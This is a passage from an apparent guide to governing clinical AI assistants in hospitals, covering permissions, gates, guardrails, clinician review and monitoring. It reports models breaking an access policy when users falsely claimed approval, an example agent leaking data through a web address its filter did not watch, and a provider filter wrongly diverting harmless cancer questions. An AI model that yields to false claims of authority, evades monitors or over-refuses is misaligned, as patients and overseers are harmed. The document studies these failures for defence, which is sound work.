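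The expiry date makes the committee review the assistant again. Without one, an approval based on a 2026 test would still be valid in 2030 unless someone withdrew it.

### Four ways to impose one rule

The hospital can enforce the rule on doses by instructing the model, filtering its drafts, withholding a permission in the health record, or requiring a nurse's signature.

| Method | What it can stop | How it fails |
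|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "Never advise a patient about a dose" | Most drafts with dosing advice | The model misreads or ignores it, especially if the patient presses for an answer |
| Output filter that looks for dosing advice | Advice in wording that the filter recognises | It misses "double up tonight" and blocks "take two copies of the form" |
| Missing permission: the assistant's account cannot edit prescriptions | Every change to the prescription through that account, whatever the model outputs | It has no effect on what a message says. An update or a shared account can restore the permission without anyone noticing |
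| Required signature: no reply leaves until a nurse approves it | Any bad advice that the nurse recognises | The nurse approves without reading, or does not know the right dose. If nobody is free to sign, the patient waits |

The missing permission is the easiest to test. An administrator can log in to the assistant's account, try to change a prescription and confirm that the system blocks the change. To test the instruction, the team has to read hundreds of drafts and could still miss a rare failure. But withholding the permission enforces only half of the rule, since a patient can act on a message even if no one edits her prescription. The hospital depends on the instruction, the filter and the nurse for the other half, and it is uncertain how often nurses and doctors catch a model's errors.

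In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured the difference between telling a model not to do something and preventing it. Their rule was that a model should not look up a patient's identity unless the task requires it. They gave five models a tool that returned identifying details from 100 invented records, then set them clinical tasks that could be done without it. They wrote the rule at four levels of strictness and phrased the requests in seven ways, some of which pushed the model to break the rule.

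In three of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, stricter wording cut the rate of unnecessary lookups from between 14% and 97% at the loosest level to between 1% and 7% at the strictest. The remaining lookups came mostly from requests that overrode the policy or falsely claimed approval. Across the three stricter levels, a false claim of approval led these models to use the tool in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request.

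Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup, and GPT-5.5 made none at the two strictest levels, so a hospital with a good model can expect much better compliance than Weissman found in 2024. But at one level, Claude skipped 15% of the lookups that other tasks required, which in a clinic might mean a letter without a name on it.

The team then added a check between the model's request and the tool, and tested it on requests from DeepSeek. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker, it blocked every unnecessary lookup and wrongly blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule that opened the tool only for certain types of task made no errors. That result was almost guaranteed, because the rule used the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, and it will do worse in a hospital where staff choose the wrong task type. Still, Lee and colleagues sensibly recommend the fixed rule wherever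 the type of task is known, since it needs no second model and users can't persuade it to make an exception.

A hospital that read only the answers would have missed most of these violations. At the strictest level, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary lookups, depending on the model, left no trace in the final text and could be found only in the access log.

### When permissions and policy drift apart

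A hospital can write a good scope statement in January and find in June that it no longer matches the software. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, explains this by distinguishing what a system can do, which depends on how engineers built and connected it, from what an institution's policy covers. Different people set the two limits at different times, so they drift apart. Three regions result:

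- **Governed capability:** the system can do something, and a rule covers it.
- **Ungoverned capability:** the system can do something that no rule covers, which is where incidents happen.
- **Governance theatre:** a rule forbids something the system could not do anyway.

McCann's example is an agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive data, and also for credit card numbers, which the agent has no access to. The agent leaks sensitive data from the database by putting it into a web address and opening the page, a route that nobody had thought to check.

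The drafting assistant could drift in the same way. If a software update adds appointment booking, the assistant will be able to book appointments unless someone withholds the permission, even though the committee's scope statement forbids it. The committee might also take reassurance from a line that forbids ordering opioids, even though the assistant has never been able to order anything. A hospital can look for both problems by listing each permission of the assistant's account next to the line of the scope statement that allows it, and repeating this after each update.

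McCann wants to close the gap through design. The model's software would only be able to produce structured requests, such as "book appointment, patient 417, Tuesday", and a single gate would carry out or refuse each one. Every action the system could take would have to pass through the gate, so every action would fall under a rule. McCann calls this coterminous governance, and a companion paper gives a computer-checked proof that one such design has this property.

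The case against other methods relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No checker can therefore determine for every program whether it will ever break a policy. The gate avoids this problem because it only has to check whether a request has permission. The theorem matters for agents that write and run their own code, but much less for an assistant with two permitted actions, and McCann accepts that restricted systems can be easier to check. The point about drift does not depend on the theorem.

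McCann also calculates that a monitor covering 99% of the routes to an action leaves a 63% chance of at least one unmonitored action in 100. The calculation assumes that each action takes a random route, independent of the others. An assistant that saves the same kind of draft 100 times uses the same route each time, so the monitor covers either all 100 actions or none of them.

### Advice that needs no permission

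McCann restricts the argument to actions and leaves the text that models produce to other methods. This is a serious limit for clinical advice. Sending a message is an action, so a gate can hold each one until a nurse approves it. But the gate can't distinguish a message that explains where to park from one that tells a patient to take two blood thinners, because both requests have the same form. Telling them apart requires understanding the text, so the hospital still has to rely on filters and nurses.

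In a chatbot that talks directly to patients, every reply is an action of this kind, so a gate that held each one for approval would make conversation unworkable. Neither a gate nor a filter can catch omissions.

The hospital can restrict what the model says, much as permissions restrict what it does, by limiting it to approved replies. For any message about a missed dose, the software might let the model choose from only three replies that a pharmacist has approved, such as one that asks for the drug's name and gives a number to call. A wrong choice could still do harm, but the pharmacist would have read every reply the patient could receive. This method suits common questions with few safe answers, but it would be useless for taking a medical history.

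### Guardrailed AMIE

Google tried another approach for history-taking. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that talks freely with the patient to take a history but gives no individual medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis for that patient or a tailored recommendation on treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle.

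The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and divided the work among three agents. A dialogue agent took the history, asked questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, then summarised the conversation for the patient to correct. A guardrail agent checked every reply for individual advice and could revise it up to three times before the patient saw it. The team added this agent because an anxious patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one even when instructed not to. After the interview, a third agent wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

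A primary care physician then opened the transcript, the note and the draft on one screen. The physician could edit them and release the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation. This review could happen hours after the interview, so the physician did not have to watch the interview live.

The team tested the design with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Under UK guidance, physician assistants are expected to manage the conditions in half of the scenarios but not those in the other half. Each actor played the same scenario in three text chats, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. AMIE and the clinicians were all instructed to withhold individual advice. Experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians graded them.

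| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Interviews that definitely contained such advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as graded by a model | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after the physician's review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

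Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But graders approved of the physician's decision in only half of the AMIE cases. The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 7% of the scenarios and made it worse in 22%.

The comparison probably makes AMIE look better than it is. Doctors learn to explain their thinking as they take a history, and these doctors had not been trained to withhold it or to consult by text. The actors also had a script, whereas real patients wander off the subject and forget things. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates the clinicians.

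In six of the 60 AMIE interviews, the grader saw possible individual advice. One example was a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which many people would not count as medical advice. Three raters had earlier labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. A hospital that writes "no individual advice" into a scope statement should attach examples, or two auditors will reach different failure rates from the same transcripts.

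The design combines a governance boundary with a model-level one. A physician must approve the message with the diagnosis before it is sent. Replies during the interview are sent immediately, and only the instruction and the guardrail agent limit what they contain. A hospital that copied the design would also need an exception for emergencies. Telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is individual advice under the definition, but it cannot wait for a physician's review.

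In the later Boston study, AMIE did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers. This gave patients more information, but a physician had to watch every chat from start to finish, so few clinics could spare the staff to use it routinely.

### The Clinical Harness

A hospital with a dozen AI tools needs some way to apply a dozen scope statements. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose software that would sit between the tools and patient care and check each use against registered limits. Every tool would need a "skill card", which resembles a scope statement and also records the evidence for the limits and the fallback if a check fails. The harness has four layers:

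1. **Guardrails** check that the input is complete and in range, block requests outside the registered scope and demand a clinician's confirmation for high-risk decisions.
2. **The registry** stores the skill cards. A tool without a card cannot run.
3. **Orchestration** moves the patient's case along a fixed pathway, so the model cannot decide for itself which tool comes next.
4. **Audit and monitoring** record inputs, versions, outputs and clinicians' decisions, and can restrict or suspend a tool after repeated problems.

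The example covers nine osteoporosis tools, from patient education to surgical planning. The tool that suggests treatment has a limit similar to the drafting assistant's. Its card forbids it to place orders, prescribe or adjust doses. It also checks allergies and kidney function, and a clinician must confirm any change of medicine.

None of this has been tested. Xu and colleagues produced no data or code and describe the nine tools as a specification. They suggest testing the tools separately, running the harness silently, then studying it in live care with clinicians in control. Until then, the skill card is the useful part, since a hospital can fill one in without new software. The cards would also help when two tools each work well but assume different units or patient groups, a problem that separate approvals miss.

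In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) tested a different kind of harness, software that tracked progress, checked results and enforced permissions. They gave eight agents 342 simulated tasks involving health records, insurance paperwork and medical images, with and without the software. Task success was higher with the software in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and setting. This shows that the software around a model can make it more capable, but not that Xu's design would prevent harm to patients.

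### Permissions for agents in the health record

The drafting assistant only saves text for a nurse. An agent in the health record might also order a blood test or send a referral, so the hospital has to decide what the agent's account may do. The usual principle is least privilege, which gives an account only the access its job requires. The assistant's scope statement follows this principle by leaving out the medication list, which the assistant doesn't need if it never answers questions about medicines.

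Hospitals find it difficult to give an agent only the access it needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that connections to health records typically give broad access, even when an agent needs only part of one record, for example to summarise a patient's heart history. Agents also do not always choose the least powerful tool that would work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time.

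Hospitals give staff access by role because nobody could reset a nurse's permissions before every task. An AI agent's tasks arrive as text, so software could work out which permissions each task needs, grant them, and withdraw them afterwards. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible and notes that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. The software could still misjudge a task and grant too much access.

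Writing to the record should have tighter limits than reading it. Other clinicians will rely on what the agent writes, and other AI tools will summarise it, so an error can spread long after the visit. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would lead to "terrible mistakes" once enough patients were involved. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) uses a referral to show that a phrase like "automating intake" covers four separate steps: reading the document, suggesting where it should go, placing it in a queue and updating the record. A hospital might allow the first three and reserve the last for staff.

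Health record vendors already restrict what outside software can write to their systems. According to *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), vendors broadly standardise how this software reads records, but a hospital often has to negotiate the right for it to place orders or send referrals. This restriction protects patients for now, but the vendor can remove it, so the hospital should still have its own.

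ClinGuard, a design from Duke, keeps high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, and demands more certainty before actions that staff cannot reverse. Whether staff can undo an action depends on who has already acted on it:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reasonable permission for a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Allowed |
| Book a routine appointment | Usually, if someone notices before the patient travels | Allowed within set clinics, with a daily check |
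| Add a note to the record | Partly; a correction may not reach everyone who read it | Draft until a clinician signs |
| Send advice to a patient | No; a second message may come too late | Draft until a nurse approves |
| Change a prescription | Only until the patient takes or misses a dose | None |

The table omits reading because it does not change the record, but reading can breach a patient's privacy, which nobody can undo. Limits also cannot depend only on whether an action is reversible. Staff can cancel one wrongly booked scan, but 500 would fill the department for weeks, so an agent needs a limit on how many actions it takes as well as on which ones.

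ClinGuard has been bench-tested but not used in live care. Wu and colleagues planted faults in proposed discharge plans, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data, and checked whether the software caught them. It intercepted 91% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87% of 500 in records from real patients. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds. But the team designed the faults around the software's rules, and ordinary mistakes may look different. ClinGuard also approved none of the transactions in the test, partly because the records lacked required forms. The test therefore doesn't show how often it would approve a good plan, and staff will soon look for ways around software that blocks too many.

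For the riskiest actions, some designs require proof that somebody has done the necessary checks. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes letting an agent prescribe a controlled drug only after it collects signed, expiring confirmations from the health record, a drug interaction checker and a register of prescribing licences. The false claims of approval that worked so well on the models in Lee's experiment would fail under this design, because the system would ignore anything the agent or user merely asserted. The confirmations would not show that the drug was a good choice for the patient. A hospital can also rule out a class of drugs entirely, as Utah does in its trial of automated renewals.

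### Who has the final say over an action?

The hospital and the AI provider may disagree about what the system should do. In June 2026 Anthropic's filter diverted many harmless questions about cancer, and an oncology service could not have overruled it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two positions on who should decide.

One position gives special authority to the provider, which knows most about the model's abilities and can see dangers before any customer does. Wang treats Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the main representative of this position. Amodei has argued that frontier models need testing and audits, and that their release should be blocked or reversed if they fail to meet safety standards. The other position gives final authority over each important action to the organisation that authorises it and answers for the result. A provider does not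 know the hospital's approval rules or contracts. Wang warns that a provider with the last word would have "authority without consequence".

Wang reads the public frameworks as mostly favouring the deployer. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and Singapore's guidance on agents lean strongly that way, as does Japan's policy. Canada's voluntary code addresses both developers and managers of AI systems. The EU puts more responsibility on providers but also gives deployers duties. Wang ends by assigning control over the release of dangerous capabilities to providers and decisions on particular actions to deployers.

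That division is sensible, but Wang overstates how far apart the two sides are. Amodei's proposals concern whether a model is safe to release, and someone could accept all of them and still leave every prescription to the hospital. Wang also favours a system from earlier work for certifying actions, which suits the conclusion that deployers should be in charge.

The argument that an organisation should have the final say over what its AI agent may do, because it bears the consequences, is weaker in medicine than in business. If an agent places a bad order for office chairs, the company that authorised it pays. If an agent doubles a dose of blood thinner, the hospital may face a lawsuit, but the patient suffers the bleeding. A hospital under pressure to save money could authorise something its patients would never have agreed to, so regulators and the patient's own consent have to limit the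 hospital too.

A practical rule is that the provider and the hospital can each refuse an action, but only the hospital, through a clinician with the right to prescribe, can authorise a dose change. The provider's refusal prevents some harm that the hospital would miss, without having the provider treat a patient it knows nothing about. Refusals can do harm, particularly if a model stops halfway through a discharge or the provider suspends it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Any advance notice in the contract should therefore cover suspensions as well as updates, and the hospital needs enough nurses who can answer messages without the model's drafts.

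## Does review by a clinician catch the model's errors?

The rule that the drafting assistant must never change a dose depends on a nurse reading the draft and noticing any violation. Most hospital controls on language models rely on a clinician in this way, but how well this works depends on when the clinician reads the output.

Review before release holds each of the model's replies until someone approves it. Only this kind of review can stop a wrong answer from reaching a patient, such as one who forgot to take her blood thinner, but it also makes every patient wait for the reviewer.

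When replies are reviewed after they are sent, a pharmacist might read all of Friday's replies on Saturday morning. If one of them told a patient to take two tablets at nine on Friday, the pharmacist can only phone her and check for bleeding. Later review works better for errors that take effect slowly, such as a referral to the wrong clinic, which staff can correct before the appointment.

Reviewing only a sample of the assistant's replies can miss the dangerous ones. If the assistant drafts 1,000 replies a week and ten are dangerous, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Sampling can reveal that the assistant often gets a certain kind of question wrong, so the hospital can fix the problem for future patients, but it does very little to protect this week's patients.

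### Drafted messages with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) ran the experiment that most closely resembles use of the drafting assistant. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

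On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work, since no real patient would receive the replies. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which gave the doctors more reason to stay alert than a nurse who sees one bad draft in 100 would have. The experiment also had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it cannot show whether patients would be safer without the drafts.

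### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, as about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

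A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice, with or without an AI assistant on the screen. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but even doctors who could not see the suggestion often made the same error. Hard cases mislead doctors and models in the same way, and a reviewer is unlikely to catch an error she would have made herself.

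The largest effect comes from an older kind of system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

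*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found that senior readers were less likely to be misled by the model. Hospitals have a financial reason to give routine review to junior staff, but these results suggest that junior staff are the most likely to follow the model.

### How a better model can make reviewers less careful

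The number of errors that reach patients equals the number the model makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. If the assistant produced one dangerous draft every two weeks and nurses missed two-thirds of them, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, one would reach a patient about every three weeks.

A better model makes fewer errors, but its reviewers may also grow less careful because they so rarely find anything wrong. These invented figures show how the two effects combine:

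| Model and reviewers | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Share missed | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Much better model, equally careful reviewers | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Much better model, less careful reviewers | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Slightly better model, less careful reviewers | 20 | 80% | 16 |

The much better model would prevent 12 of the 16 errors that used to reach patients if reviewers stayed equally careful. With less careful reviewers it prevents eight, a third fewer. The slightly better model makes half as many errors, but reviewers miss twice as large a share of them, so as many errors reach patients as before.

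This effect has a limit, because at worst reviewers miss every error. A model that makes fewer than 16 errors per 1,000 drafts is safer than the old arrangement even if nobody reads its drafts.

The 80% is only a guess, because none of the experiments above gave reviewers models of different quality. Every radiologist in the mammogram experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions made them less careful.

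Reviewers can also spoil correct output. In Vedadi's study of AMIE, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 1,000 drafts, and careful reviewers catch six of them but introduce an error into one of every 100 correct drafts. They would add about ten errors and remove six. The review could still be worthwhile if the errors removed were more serious than those added, as a doubled dose is more serious than a wrong room number. But a hospital that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate how much they help.

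### When the software checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see patients and make decisions themselves, while a tool called AI Consult looks for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works. When an officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

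- **Green:** no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read.
- **Red:** a possible danger, in a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda also had to loosen the threshold for gaps in the patient's history, because the tool raised so many red alerts that officers might have started to ignore them.

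Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer visit with such an error in every 14. The share of visits in this group that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. But the authors work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and raters who see only the notes may mistake better documentation for better care.

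*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a stricter test at the same clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers with the tool again wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

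Those raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, but the clinics contributed patients to the two groups in different proportions. One contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the data were compatible with effects from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The tool therefore probably improves decisions, but nobody has shown that it improves patients' health.

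Whether the model checks the clinician or the clinician checks the model matters most when the check fails. If AI Consult misses an error or the officer ignores the alert, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway, but if a nurse misses an error in a model's draft, the model has introduced an error that reaches the patient. An officer at Penda has also usually formed an opinion before seeing the model's, and fatigue doesn't affect the software, even after 300 sets of notes.

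This kind of check can also catch omissions, which a filter on the model's output cannot. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert suggesting a heart check because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an unusual sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

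But AI Consult also depends on a person to act on its alerts. The experts who reviewed red alerts from the trial found most of them sound, but officers followed only 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. The software required officers to acknowledge every red alert, but it could not make them change the treatment.

In the case of the missed blood thinner, a hospital could let the nurse write her own reply and have software check it against the patient's prescription before she sends it. The hospital would give up the time that drafting is supposed to save, but that may not be much. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted an answer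 to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about a study of 146,000 conversations, reports that correcting drafts can also take up doctors' time.

### Do sources and explanations help?

Hospitals usually have the clinician check the model. A hospital that keeps this arrangement can try to make checking easier by having the model cite its sources. Citations can also help a product meet the FDA's independent-review criterion.

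In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 doctors in dermatology would catch an AI system's errors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

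In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may simply have been harder. Still, a citation seems to reassure doctors whether or not the answer is right. On a subset of questions, three doctors judged that only 61% of the individual sources supported the answer. A hospital should therefore check whether the AI's citations support its answers before counting them as a safeguard.

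The form of a model's explanation may also affect whether clinicians catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 101 US radiologists one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice or none, and asked each to diagnose 20 cases. Compared with radiologists without AI, those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate, and those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses did little better. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% when step-by-step reasoning accompanied a wrong diagnosis.

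This is awkward for the FDA's 2022 guidance, which gave developers a reason to offer several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see a list of five options as complete and stop looking for a sixth. But part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often when it used that format. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A hospital would have to test its own product's explanations, including explanations of wrong answers.

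### Asking the clinician to decide first

If people tend to follow the first answer they see, one remedy is to have doctors give their own before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

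This result counts against requiring every doctor to decide first as a way to raise average accuracy. But the AI alone scored about 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy, and the researchers did not plant any errors. Deciding first might still help in the rarer cases where the model is wrong, but it is not enough by itself. All of Chanda's doctors answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed.

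Whether the doctor or the model went first also affected the model's answers. When the model received the doctor's three diagnoses along with the case, all three appeared in its own analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor could mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. To get an independent second opinion, the hospital should have the software lock the model's answer before giving the model the doctor's diagnoses.

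Another remedy is to show reviewers which answers to distrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each answer, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. A green light could also do harm when all the models share a mistake, because the reviewer would have less reason to check the answer. The result is still promising because a hospital can have other models rate every draft and let the nurse spend her time on the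 doubtful ones.

### Limiting volume and planting test errors

None of these experiments varied how many outputs a reviewer had to read, so they can't be used to set a specific limit. A hospital can at least calculate how much time a reviewer has for each output. A nurse who must approve 240 drafts in two hours has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to check the directions to a car park but not to find a drug, its dose and the latest clinic letter. In New York, the simplest way to reduce the load would have been to stop drafting replies to messages that didn't need one.

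Hospitals can also measure their reviewers' performance by planting errors in the queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. None of these studies tested whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert over time, but Biro's experiment shows that it can reveal a problem a satisfaction survey would miss.

For the drafting assistant, a pharmacist could write 50 faulty drafts for invented patients and spread them over several weeks. A hard stop would keep these drafts from leaving the hospital even if a nurse approved them. If nurses missed 20 of the 50, the estimated miss rate for such errors would be 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 26% to 55%. Multiplying the miss rate by the error rate from the silent trial gives an estimate of how often dangerous replies would get through.

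The planted errors should include both wrong doses and omissions, such as a reply that fails to ask about bleeding. Nurses should know that the tests happen, but not which drafts are fake, and managers should use the results to improve the process. If managers use the results to punish nurses, the nurses may start rewriting good drafts to be safe. The tests also take time away from real patients, so the hospital should plant only as many errors as it needs for a useful estimate.

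### When a signature is a real control

A nurse's signature on the blood thinner reply protects the patient only if the nurse could have found the mistake. She needs to see the prescription and know, or be able to look up, what to do about a missed dose of that drug. She also needs enough time to check the draft, and permission to reject it and call a pharmacist without falling behind on a target for replies per hour. Under its scope statement, the drafting assistant has no access to the medication list, but the nurse must have it.

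A hospital does not know whether its review works until it has measured how many errors get through. A 99% approval rate by nurses could mean that the AI's drafts were excellent or that the nurses approved them without reading them. Agreement rates between doctors and an AI system, such as those from Utah's trial of prescription renewals, can be just as ambiguous if the doctors saw the system's answer before giving their own.

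If the nurse has 30 seconds and can't see the prescription, her signature mainly determines whom the hospital can blame. The hospital can truthfully say that a registered nurse approved the reply, even though it chose the pace and the screen that made the error hard to see. If nurses miss most of the dangerous drafts planted to test them, adding a second signature may not help much, because each nurse may assume that the other has checked. The hospital would do better to stop the assistant from drafting replies about doses and send those messages straight to a pharmacist.

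## How is a system watched after launch, and when is it stopped?

A hospital approves a specific model and instructions for specific patients and staff. If any of these change after launch, the approval is based on tests of a system that the hospital no longer runs. The drafting assistant's scope statement expires on 30 June 2027, but its test results could be out of date months earlier.

### Why an approval goes out of date

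The most obvious cause is a new model. Providers update and retire versions on their own schedule, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital may not always know when a vendor has changed a model. The new version will probably be better on average, but it could be worse at the task the hospital relies on.

Staff also find new uses, as they did at Saint-Luc. Duke did not design Scout to recommend treatment, but Yeh and colleagues found that in about 15% of tasks, staff asked it for an evaluation or a derived result, a category that includes calculations, risk assessments and recommendations. Among registered nurses, the share was 43%. Many of these requests were probably harmless, but a hospital that tested only the tool's summaries would know little about how well it handled them.

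A system's performance can drift even if nobody changes the model or how they use it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff code diagnoses as causes. It also notes that models built before COVID-19 performed unpredictably once the pandemic began. When clinical guidelines change, a model may keep recommending outdated treatment.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that drift works differently in language models. An older model that predicts sepsis has learned from one set of patients, so it will get worse as the hospital's patients come to differ from them. A language model wasn't trained on that task or those patients, so it won't necessarily decline steadily. Its performance depends more on its instructions, how current its knowledge is, and where it is used. A hospital should therefore expect sudden changes, for example after an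 update, at least as much as gradual ones.

### What a hospital can monitor

Stanford opened the chat version of ChatEHR, its assistant for searching and summarising records, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors whether the system runs without faults, whether its outputs are right, and whether they affect care or workload.

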